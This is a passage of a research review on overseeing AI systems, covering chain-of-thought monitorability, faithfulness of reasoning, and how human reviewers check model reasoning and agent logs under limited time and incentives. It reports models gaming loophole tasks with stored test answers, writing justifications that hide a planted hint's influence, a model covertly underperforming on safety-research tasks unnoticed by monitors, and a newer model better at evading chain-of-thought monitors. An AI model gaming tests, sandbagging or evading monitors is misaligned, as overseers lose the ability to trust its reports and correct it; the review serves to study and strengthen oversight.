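
Anwar and colleagues call the first term the information gap and the second the elicitation error. The monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal reader's by at most the square root of twice the sum of these two terms. If each term is 0.01 nats, the shortfall is at most 20 percentage points.

Suppose a model reasons that the tests use only three inputs, so a lookup will be enough, and then submits a table of three stored answers. A monitor that predicts a working function with a small cache has an information gap, because it misjudged what the reasoning would lead to. If the monitor predicts the table exactly but classifies it as a reasonable shortcut, that is an elicitation error.

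An overseer can shrink the information gap by choosing a monitor that better predicts this particular model, or by training one on samples of the model's prompts, reasoning and outputs. A model that wrote in a private code would create a large gap, though OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no sign that its GPT-6 Astra model hides reasoning in unrelated text. An overseer can reduce elicitation error by using a more capable monitor, allowing more computation per verdict, or explaining more clearly what counts as a violation.

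Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate in current models. One way to check is to give the monitor the finished output, which leaves nothing to predict, so any remaining error must come from judgement. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind, though for a different purpose, in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A jury of three OpenAI models graded security analyses written by DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each juror saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer.

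On 59 fresh cases, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, while answering "correct" every time would have matched 53%. The jury unanimously accepted one analysis claiming that null characters embedded in a string would overflow a block of memory. The claim was wrong because every function involved stops at the same null character. A second human expert, given the same materials as the jury, agreed with the first expert moderately well (a kappa of 0.56), while the jury's kappa with either expert was about 0.15. So the materials contained information that the jury failed to use. This was a small test, with one set of jurors from one company.

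Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When Li and colleagues required it to quote evidence from the code for every precondition of a vulnerability, it called almost nothing correct. The stricter instruction seems to have raised the jury's threshold for calling an analysis correct without much improving its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell correct analyses from incorrect ones.

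### Faithfulness, coverage and legibility

Researchers call a text faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, which is a separate matter from what a reader can predict from the text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for faithfulness. Reversing a step must change the answer. The answer must depend on the steps and not on some unstated motive. The text must include every critical factor, and the steps must be sound reasoning.

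Models often fail the third condition. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues review, researchers planted an answer in the prompt, and models usually adopted it and wrote out a justification. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues concede that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, since an explanation need not list every influence. Even so, a reader who assumed the written justification was the real reason for the answer would usually have been wrong.

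Such a text can still be monitorable for some purposes. A monitor given a derivation that ends in the model's answer would do very well at predicting that answer but badly at detecting the influence of the planted hint. A text may also reflect the computation accurately but be too technical for the monitor to judge.

Li and colleagues found both mismatches. In the security study, they located a direction in DeepSeek-14B's internal activity that corresponded to spotting a vulnerability. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that a step the model wrote down contributed to its answer, yet the jury couldn't grade the analyses. In a second study, the prompt included a hint attributed to an authority, and a monitor correctly sorted a small set of cases by whether the hint had changed the answer. Seven analyses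 of the model's internals failed to isolate a mechanism, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remained unknown. The monitor's success is also less impressive because a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

Anwar and colleagues' framework covers monitorability, and only for properties of the output. They are unsure that it extends to properties of the process, such as whether a model detects that it is being tested. Faithfulness matters directly for those properties.

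Coverage and legibility describe the text itself. Coverage is how fully the text sets out the steps that lead to the answer, and legibility is how easily a given reader can follow it. A text with full coverage can still be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a complete method. But its internal activity showed that it had partly relied on something closer to a memorised table.

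Anwar and colleagues trained small Qwen models on three tasks that each had a loophole, then used GPT-5.4-mini to score both qualities from 0 to 4. A model could pass the Python problems by storing the answers to the visible tests, and any negative number earned full reward on the mathematics problems. The Lean task was the one described above. The rows below come from training on the task reward alone, and the fourth column is the share of outputs that did not cheat.

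| Task | Outputs that cheat | Monitor's accuracy | Accuracy if it passed everything | Coverage | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Python problems | 95.7% | 92.5% | 4.3% | 0.81 | 4.00 |
| Hard mathematics | 99.1% | 31.9% | 0.9% | 2.13 | 3.97 |
| Translation into Lean | 85.1% | 16.0% | 14.9% | 0.98 | 4.00 |

Legibility is almost perfect in every row, whether the monitor caught most of the cheating or hardly any. Coverage is no better a guide to how much the monitor caught. The monitor did best where coverage was lowest, possibly because a very short text can still mention the stored answers. Its 92.5% score isn't evidence that it could tell cheating from honest code, because flagging everything would have scored 95.7%. The loopholes were also easier to find than most real ones, since Anwar and colleagues had shown the Python model examples of cheating and hinted at negative answers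 in the mathematics prompt.

### Measuring monitorability in deployed models

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI tests it during training and before deployment with a suite of evaluations. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets. In each test, a model performs a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did.

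The tests come in three kinds. Intervention tests change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and measure whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and measure whether the monitor can identify the steps taken. Outcome-property tests measure how well the monitor can predict something measurable about the output, such as whether the code games its tests.

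OpenAI summarises the results in a score called g-mean² (the squared geometric mean). *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which applies six of these evaluations to 12 models, defines it for outcome tests as the detection rate multiplied by the share of good cases that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, which avoids the problem with accuracy in the table above. But an extreme threshold lowers the score heavily. With the assumed false-alarm rate, Anthropic's testers would score about 0.13, while tossing a coin for each command would score 0.25, even though only the testers' verdicts carry any information.

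*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) evaluates open models with a different measure, taken from the MonitorBench benchmark. If a hint raises a model's pass rate from 50% to 80%, at least 30 of every 80 passes, or 37.5%, must be due to the hint. A monitor that attributes 30% of the passes to the hint then scores 0.30/0.375, or 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. The formula has no penalty for false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every pass to the hint would get the maximum score. Scores from the two measures are not comparable.

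OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most detailed results for a deployed model, comparing GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested a monitor that saw the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answers alone, or everything. For both models, the monitor did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the actions and final answers. Real monitors benefit because the reasoning often contains in plain words what they would otherwise have to work out from the actions, though an ideal overseer that had the output would gain nothing from the model's reasoning, at least for properties that the output settles.

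Astra scored lower than Sol on monitorability at most chain-of-thought lengths, and also when the monitor saw everything. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which were more often empty or nearly so and left out or softened the evidence the monitor needed. In three test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. It remained in two others, which tested destructive actions and health questions involving a patient's opinion. In those two, the added cue shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them with reasoning that looked independent of the cue. This is the same failure as with the unacknowledged hints, and such unfaithful reasoning can lower monitorability.

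Astra did better than Sol when the monitor saw only actions. In some tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often cited the cue that had influenced them. In a test with a secret side task, however, Astra scored higher because it hid the leaked figures less well.

Some of the differences come from the monitor. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI attributes most of the remaining gap at short lengths to where the monitor drew the line. Elsewhere, the monitor and the grader disagreed about which file operation needed the user's consent. The monitor was also GPT-5.6 Sol. Anwar and colleagues argue that a model reading its own reasoning has no information gap, so Sol may have had an advantage that Astra lacked. OpenAI does not estimate the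 size of this effect. I am more confident that Astra writes less of what a monitor needs than I am in the exact size of the gap.

### When the task needs written reasoning

The best argument that reasoning text is informative is that a model sometimes needs the text to solve the problem. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. Whatever the person needs later must be on the board. A model likewise does a limited amount of computation for each word, and only the words carry over to the next step. If a problem takes more computation than one step allows, the intermediate results have to pass through the text. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argued from experiments that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the task requires written reasoning.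 OpenAI's finding that monitorability generally rises as chains of thought get longer is consistent with this.

Levy and colleagues use the same picture to argue for caution. A program that computes the Catalan numbers, where each term depends on all the earlier ones, might write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs all the earlier numbers to compute 42, but the list does not show the calculation. Text that is necessary for an answer must carry information about that answer, so I(O;Z|X) is above zero. But the text may not carry information about the property an overseer cares about, or may not carry it in a form the overseer can use.

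The argument has a second gap, because a task may need written reasoning even when cheating at it does not. Anwar and colleagues tested whether Qwen 7B needed its chain of thought on 100 of the hard mathematics problems. The model solved 34% of them within four attempts with it and 16% without it. On basic Python problems the difference was small, 81% against 77%. Yet the monitor did much worse on the mathematics, where written reasoning helped more. The model needs many steps to solve those problems but none to cheat by writing a negative number. Overseers should therefore ask whether the bad behaviour needs written reasoning.

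A model's text probably reveals when it is planning an elaborate theft of data, but probably not when it is holding back effort. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, relays a finding by OpenAI that Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when a coding task was presented as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks presented as work on capabilities. In most of the sessions where OpenAI's researchers first noticed the behaviour, the chain of thought showed no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors did not flag it as misalignment. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious and did not want to refuse openly. Whether or not it was strategic, an overseer who read the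 reasoning would usually have learned little about the lack of effort.

The set of tasks that need written reasoning is also shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model performs without writing reasoning. This improves as base models get better at predicting text and with some architecture changes. The second is controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form and content of its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. On chains of thought of about a thousand tokens (word fragments), Astra followed such instructions 61% of the time and Sol 16%. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

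The two proxies deserve different weight. The whiteboard argument directly implies that a model that can do more without writing has less need to write anything down. Controllability is less closely linked to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* correlates the two across its 12 models and finds that the relationship depends on the kind of instruction and the kind of test. A model that can write its reasoning entirely in lower case has shown that it can control the text, but not that it can leave out what a monitor needs.

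GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI has said it will not accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

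## Do people read a model's text correctly?

A chain of thought can contain what an overseer needs and still mislead them, because people read it as they would read human writing. They expect a sentence that states a fact to support the sentence that uses it, and they skip over phrases like "let me see". *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether these habits suit a model's reasoning by deleting sentences and observing what the model wrote next.

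### Which sentence led to which

Two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved 15 school-level word problems, and both got every one right. For each chain of thought, the researchers picked a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place and had the model write the target again. If M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) is the next sentence that the model writes, given the question q and the sentences so far, then the target depends on an earlier sentence s_c when

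M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

where ≉ means "differs in meaning". The model always took its most likely next word, so chance could not change the result. Another language model rated how similar the old and new targets were on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or less counted as dependence and 8 or more as independence, and the researchers dropped the cases in between. They also skipped the sentence just before the target, because a model that loses its last sentence simply writes that sentence again.

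Participants saw the reasoning up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked, and had to choose the only one whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they also saw how the changed target would begin.

One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence in the model's text is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice for its source is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model writes about what to work out first. Another marked sentence looks like the obvious source, since it restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

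Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 such questions each. They averaged 29.0% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Scores did not differ significantly by science or engineering background, familiarity with reasoning text, or time spent on a question. The margin over chance is less certain than 4,000 answers would suggest, because participants tended to choose the same answers. If 60% of them choose the same option on a question, the average is about one point higher when that option is right than when it is wrong, so four or five questions could account for the whole margin.

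On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option. That option was right on 10 of the 25 (40%), according to the introduction and results section. The abstract's figure of 42% must be a slip, since no whole number of questions out of 25 gives it. Guessing would get 10 or more right about 7% of the time, so agreement among readers was little guide to the truth, and pooling opinions doesn't help much when people share the same mistaken idea.

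Scores also depended on which model had written the text. Participants got 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 20.9%, which is below chance, on Qwen3's. Readers who score below chance are following a misleading cue, and the questions that Levy and colleagues published suggest that this cue is shared subject matter. In one question, DeepSeek-R1 calculates that 16 discounted glasses cost $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants traced this doubt to the sentence that calculates the discount, but it depended on the opening "Okay, let's see." When that opening was deleted, the model went straight on to state the total.

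The glasses example also shows how narrow the test is. The $64 was already on the page in both versions, and the deletion changed only whether the model paused to check it. Dependence here means that the next sentence changes, whether or not the final answer does. Most overseers want to know if the total is wrong, or if the reasoning contains a plan to cheat. The test measured neither, so someone who scored 29% might still spot both. The result matters more for a reviewer who reads the text as a record of the process to work out which consideration drove an agent's choice. *State over Tokens* warns against that kind of reading with its whiteboard comparison.

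Readers may fail partly because the text doesn't show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by its effect on the final answer. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and recorded how often it reached the same answer as before. Two sentences in one geometry solution both suggest there may be a mistake, but only the second changed the chance of reaching the same answer, raising it from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to identify the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the best result possible given the measurement noise. Training a model for this task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong but only a little when it was right.

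*ReasoningFlow* (2026) found a similar mismatch. It mapped which reasoning steps appear, from the text, to build on which others. A method that measures influence inside the model predicted those links no better than picking the most recent steps.

Du and colleagues also found that answers to easy problems have fewer important steps. Nearly every answer to the hard competition problems had at least one important step, but many answers to school-level problems had none. Those school-level problems came from the same collection that Levy's team used, so Levy's participants were tracing influence in texts where much of the reasoning may have made no difference to the answer.

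### Checking what an agent did

More often, a reviewer gets a finished task and a log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

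In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary display and could step in at any time. Person and agent together failed in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart when the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log.

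Participants called the display wordy and repetitive, but shortening the log would not have exposed most of these errors. The recipe failures mostly happened because the agent never scrolled down to a section whose heading was on the screen, and a log of the agent's actions has no entry for a step it didn't take.

In the second study, researchers tested three shorter displays that they had prepared by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a specification, which combined a checklist of what a correct answer required with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 9 of 23 wrong outputs with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked summary and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each display came with its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Participants raised one false alarm in 12 with the flowchart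 and two in 12 with the linked summary, which puts d′ at about 1 for both. They raised none with the specification, so it probably did improve sensitivity, though they took longer with it.

When participants wrongly accepted an output, they often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that they would have followed a similar process. The flowchart made this mistake easy because it showed a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent had carried out each one.

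The third study combined the specification with the full log. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the highlighted text or screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants judged four outputs with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the outputs in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
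| Confidence when accepting a right output (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The redesign improved accuracy by two judgements out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with either display, so the gain came from two fewer false alarms. Participants seemed to find errors faster with the redesign, but the uncertainty interval on that effect includes zero.

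The redesigned display affected confidence more than accuracy, and for the worse. With the ordinary display, people were more confident in their correct approvals than in their mistaken ones, so a manager could have used the ratings to decide which approvals to recheck. With the redesigned display, the ratings no longer separated correct approvals from mistaken ones. The checklist probably contributed, because it put a green tick beside any requirement that the agent's log recorded as met, even when the log was wrong. These results rest on 11 mistaken approvals per display, and participants could open the browser and redo the task themselves, which may have evened out the accuracy scores.

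### The same reasoning in a different layout

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that changing the layout clearly improved how well people checked a model's reasoning. They gave 125 undergraduates worked solutions to school mathematics problems, most with planted errors. One group read plain text. The others stepped through the same solutions as highlighted text, lines of code or a graph, with each quantity in its own colour wherever it appeared and a summary of the problem beside it.

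Participants judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with plain text and 85.6% with the graph. But nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so anyone who called them all wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the study hardly measures false alarms. Whether participants found the faulty step is better evidence, because a guess among four to seven steps is usually wrong. They found it 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the graph. The graph group was also about seven seconds faster per question, but that difference could be due to chance.

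More structure in a model's reasoning doesn't always help people check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, across arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. In the more elaborate formats, the model stated a plan before carrying it out, or split the problem into smaller questions. Participants preferred those formats but were better at detecting and locating planted errors in plain step-by-step text. With the formats they preferred, they also raised more false alarms on correct reasoning, and they trusted the reasoning highly but were not very willing to check it.

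Zhou and colleagues kept the solution's steps the same but made it easier to compare a number in the solution with the same number in the question, which is how readers catch wrong numbers. Lim and colleagues used different prompts for different formats, so the reasoning itself changed. A plan gives people something extra to read and approve of, and it can be sound even when the arithmetic is wrong.

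In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people diagnosing reasoning errors found long chains of thought repetitive and overwhelming. They also lost track of how premises led to conclusions when the model corrected itself or jumped back to an earlier point. Removing the false starts would make the reasoning easier to follow, but it would also remove the signs of difficulty that some participants looked for.

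People notice a missing step in a model's reasoning less easily than a wrong one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on chains of reasoning with different kinds of flaw and found that they rarely caught omissions, perhaps because readers fill in unstated premises as they do in ordinary argument. People who missed a flaw trusted the model about as much as those who read a flawless chain. Trust depended most on whether people agreed with the model's answer.

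### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

In the experiments so far, people checked reasoning they could mostly follow. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people on answers they could not easily verify. The 125 participants, all high-school graduates, each received eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering colleges, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

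Of the five groups of 25, one saw only the model's answer, one also saw its full reasoning, and one saw a summary of that reasoning. The other two saw explanations that another model wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments both for and against it. For d′ and c in the table, rejecting a wrong answer counts as a detection, so a higher c means more reluctance to reject.

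| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The abstract describes reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative", which overstates the results. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Each verdict carried about 0.003 bits about correctness when people saw the answer alone and 0.035 bits when they saw the reasoning. The two-sided explanation gave about as much information as the full reasoning without making people more reluctant to reject an answer, which matters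 if a missed error is worse than a false alarm. The one-sided explanation is the clearest case of persuasion, since it led to the highest acceptance of wrong answers.

With about 100 judgements of each kind per group, the 15-point gain from the reasoning is roughly two standard errors. The 7-point drop in accepted wrong answers with the two-sided explanation is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

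People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They rated the one-sided explanations most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterward. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time.

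Earlier experiments also give conflicting results about whether explanations help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Cited sources and visible inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that some explanations increase over-reliance, with Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations helped people use AI more efficiently.

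Differences in how hard answers are to check may explain much of the disagreement. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people verify an answer only if doing so takes little enough effort. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a related argument by Fok and Weld, that explanations rarely improve decisions because they rarely let people verify the answer. The coloured quantities in the mathematics study made checking easy. A one-sided argument about a hard physics problem gives the reader nothing new to check it against.

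The same review describes an experiment on warnings in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions with a standing disclaimer, highlighting on uncertain words, or advice that only implied its answer. Each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but in general none made people better at relying on the AI when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. A display of uncertainty can even replace checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw the model's uncertainty about the relations in its answer reported relying on the AI more than a baseline group did, and some said they felt no need to look further.

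The best display depends on what the reader already knows. Among Palod's participants who said they already knew a problem's answer, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the full reasoning. Among those who couldn't solve the problem, the figures were 47% with only the answer and 59% with the full reasoning. The groups were small and participants reported their own knowledge, but the pattern fits the finding that a scientific background did not help Levy's participants. Knowing the subject lets a reviewer check an answer without the model's text, but it doesn't tell them which of the model's sentences mattered.

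## What happens when there is more output than attention?

Most people in these experiments had a short list of items to judge and little else to do, but reviewers at work face a queue that can grow faster than they can read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as a simple inequality:

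V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the time reviewers have in that period. Suppose one reviewer has 480 minutes a day (C) and needs six minutes per output (L), which allows 80 reviews. If 5% of outputs contain an error and a six-minute review catches 80% of errors, the reviewer will on average catch 3.2 of the four errors in those 80 outputs and miss 0.8.

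Suppose volume doubles to 160 outputs with eight errors. If the reviewer still spends six minutes on each output, they can read only half of them, which on average catches 3.2 errors and lets 4.8 through. The reviewer could instead spend three minutes on every output, but that is better only if a three-minute review catches more than 40% of errors, half the six-minute rate. Even at 60%, it would let 3.2 errors through, four times as many as before the volume doubled.

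A study by Hossain and colleagues allows a rough comparison between reviewing every action briefly and reviewing a random half carefully. Volunteers who saw the fullest display stopped 76% of the unsafe actions they reviewed, compared with 45% for those who saw the ordinary prompt, but they took about twice as long per decision. In the same total time, they could review only about half of the actions, and so would stop 38% of all unsafe ones. Reviewing everything briefly therefore seems better, though the two groups also saw different information.

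An organisation may not notice the overload, because the number of errors caught can stay the same. In the example, a reviewer who reads half of the outputs still catches 3.2 errors a day. More accurate AI doesn't necessarily help. If the error rate halves while volume doubles, a reviewer who reads half of the outputs misses 2.4 errors a day, three times the original number.

Naito's evidence that time pressure makes reviewers lenient comes from patent offices. When a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid. Examiners also don't control how many applications they receive. Japan's patent office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

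If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more than hiring. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to institutions that anyone can send work to. A company that runs its own agents can limit V directly, or reduce L with better tools. Debate between models is one proposal for reducing L.

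### Why rare failures weaken the incentive to look

People also decide how much attention each item deserves. Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced, models attention as information that a person buys at a cost. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, set out the standard version, in which someone chooses what to learn so as to maximise

expected payoff − λ × I(X;S)

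X is the truth, S is what the person learns, and λ is the least a bit of information must be worth to justify the attention it takes. The person stops learning when the next bit is worth less than λ, not because they are lazy or careless.

Take Turan's penalties of 50 for approving a dangerous command and 1 for refusing a safe one, and suppose, for illustration, that each bit costs the reviewer 14 penalty points. The best strategy is to read until the chance of danger has either fallen to a low value a, and then approve, or risen to a high value r, and then refuse. The two values satisfy

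a / r = 2^(−50/14)  and  (1 − a) / (1 − r) = 2^(1/14)

The stakes are 50 points if the command is dangerous and 1 point if it is safe, and each exponent is the stake divided by the points deducted per bit. Solving the equations gives a = 0.44% and r = 5.3%, whatever the base rate. If a command's initial probability of being dangerous is below 0.44%, the reviewer approves it unread because the risk is already low enough.

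When 1% of commands are dangerous, this reviewer catches 61% of them and refuses 11% of safe ones. At 0.5%, the reviewer catches only 13% and refuses about 1% of safe ones. At 0.4%, the reviewer reads nothing and catches nothing. The penalties and the reviewer's ability are the same in all three cases.

The model probably understates the problem. It assumes that the attention a check requires is proportional to the uncertainty it removes, so ruling out a rare danger takes little attention. But a command takes about as long to read when danger is rare as when it is common. If reading takes a fixed amount of attention, the benefit per unit of attention falls roughly in proportion to the base rate of danger.

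Advice from an automated monitor can also make people stop reading. Chen, Lin and Huang prove that this never lowers the average quality of decisions if the question has two possible answers, such as "dangerous or safe", but can if it has three. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may be in one of three conditions. Treatment helps in two of them and harms in the third. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip a test that would have improved the decision. The proof assumes the doctor knows how reliable the advice is, so it doesn't cover people who trust a monitor too much.

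Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), but it uses more of their already scarce attention.

### Paying people to oversee reliable AI

In the rational-inattention model, the reviewer bears the penalty for a mistake. An employee usually doesn't, so an employer who can't observe effort has to reward results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in a theoretical model that such rewards become very expensive as AI improves.

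Suppose a reviewer values the effort of checking an output at $1, and checking reveals any error. The employer pays a bonus for each output that turns out to be correct. A reviewer who approves without looking loses the bonus only when the AI was wrong, so checking is worthwhile only if the bonus times the error rate exceeds $1. The bonus must be above $10 if the AI errs 10% of the time, $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%. The employer also pays it on nearly every output, since nearly all of them are correct.

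Spot checks don't solve this, because an employer who verifies a random tenth of the outputs must make the bonus on each ten times as large to give the same incentive. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any pay proportional to correct outputs, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated rules based on correctness also require growing payments, but for risk-neutral reviewers the proven minimum grows only with log(1/p). As the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, that minimum triples, while the payment in the proportional scheme rises a hundredfold. A better contract might therefore reduce the payments considerably, though a lower bound doesn't show that such a contract exists.

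These theorems cover pay that depends on whether the final outputs are correct, so they don't apply to a bounty for each real error caught. At an error rate of 0.1%, a bounty of just over $1,000 costs the employer only about $1 per output. But the reviewer would check a thousand outputs, on average, for each payment, and most people would want extra pay for that risk.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. With probability ρ, the employer replaces the AI's output with a wrong one whose correct answer is known, and pays a bonus b if the reviewer fixes it. In their simplest example, the chance of catching an error equals the reviewer's effort e, which runs from 0 to 1 and costs e²/2. A reviewer who is neutral about risk then chooses

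e = ρ × b

The share of errors the reviewer catches doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate. If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays $10 for each one fixed, the reviewer catches half of all errors, planted and real, and the bonuses average 25 cents per task. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm that finds vigilance too expensive may reasonably delay adopting the AI, accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The firm may do better with an AI with predictable weak spots, because people then know where to look.

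### Vigilance and rare targets

Even well-paid reviewers have limited attention. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace research on sustained attention back to Norman Mackworth's 1948 laboratory studies, in which people became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they watched. The decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it occurring in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

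Researchers disagree about whether people lose sensitivity over time or become more reluctant to report a target. The Anthropic testers' decline over a session left the same question open. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that growing reluctance explains much of the vigilance decline. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and say its explanation is still a central open question.

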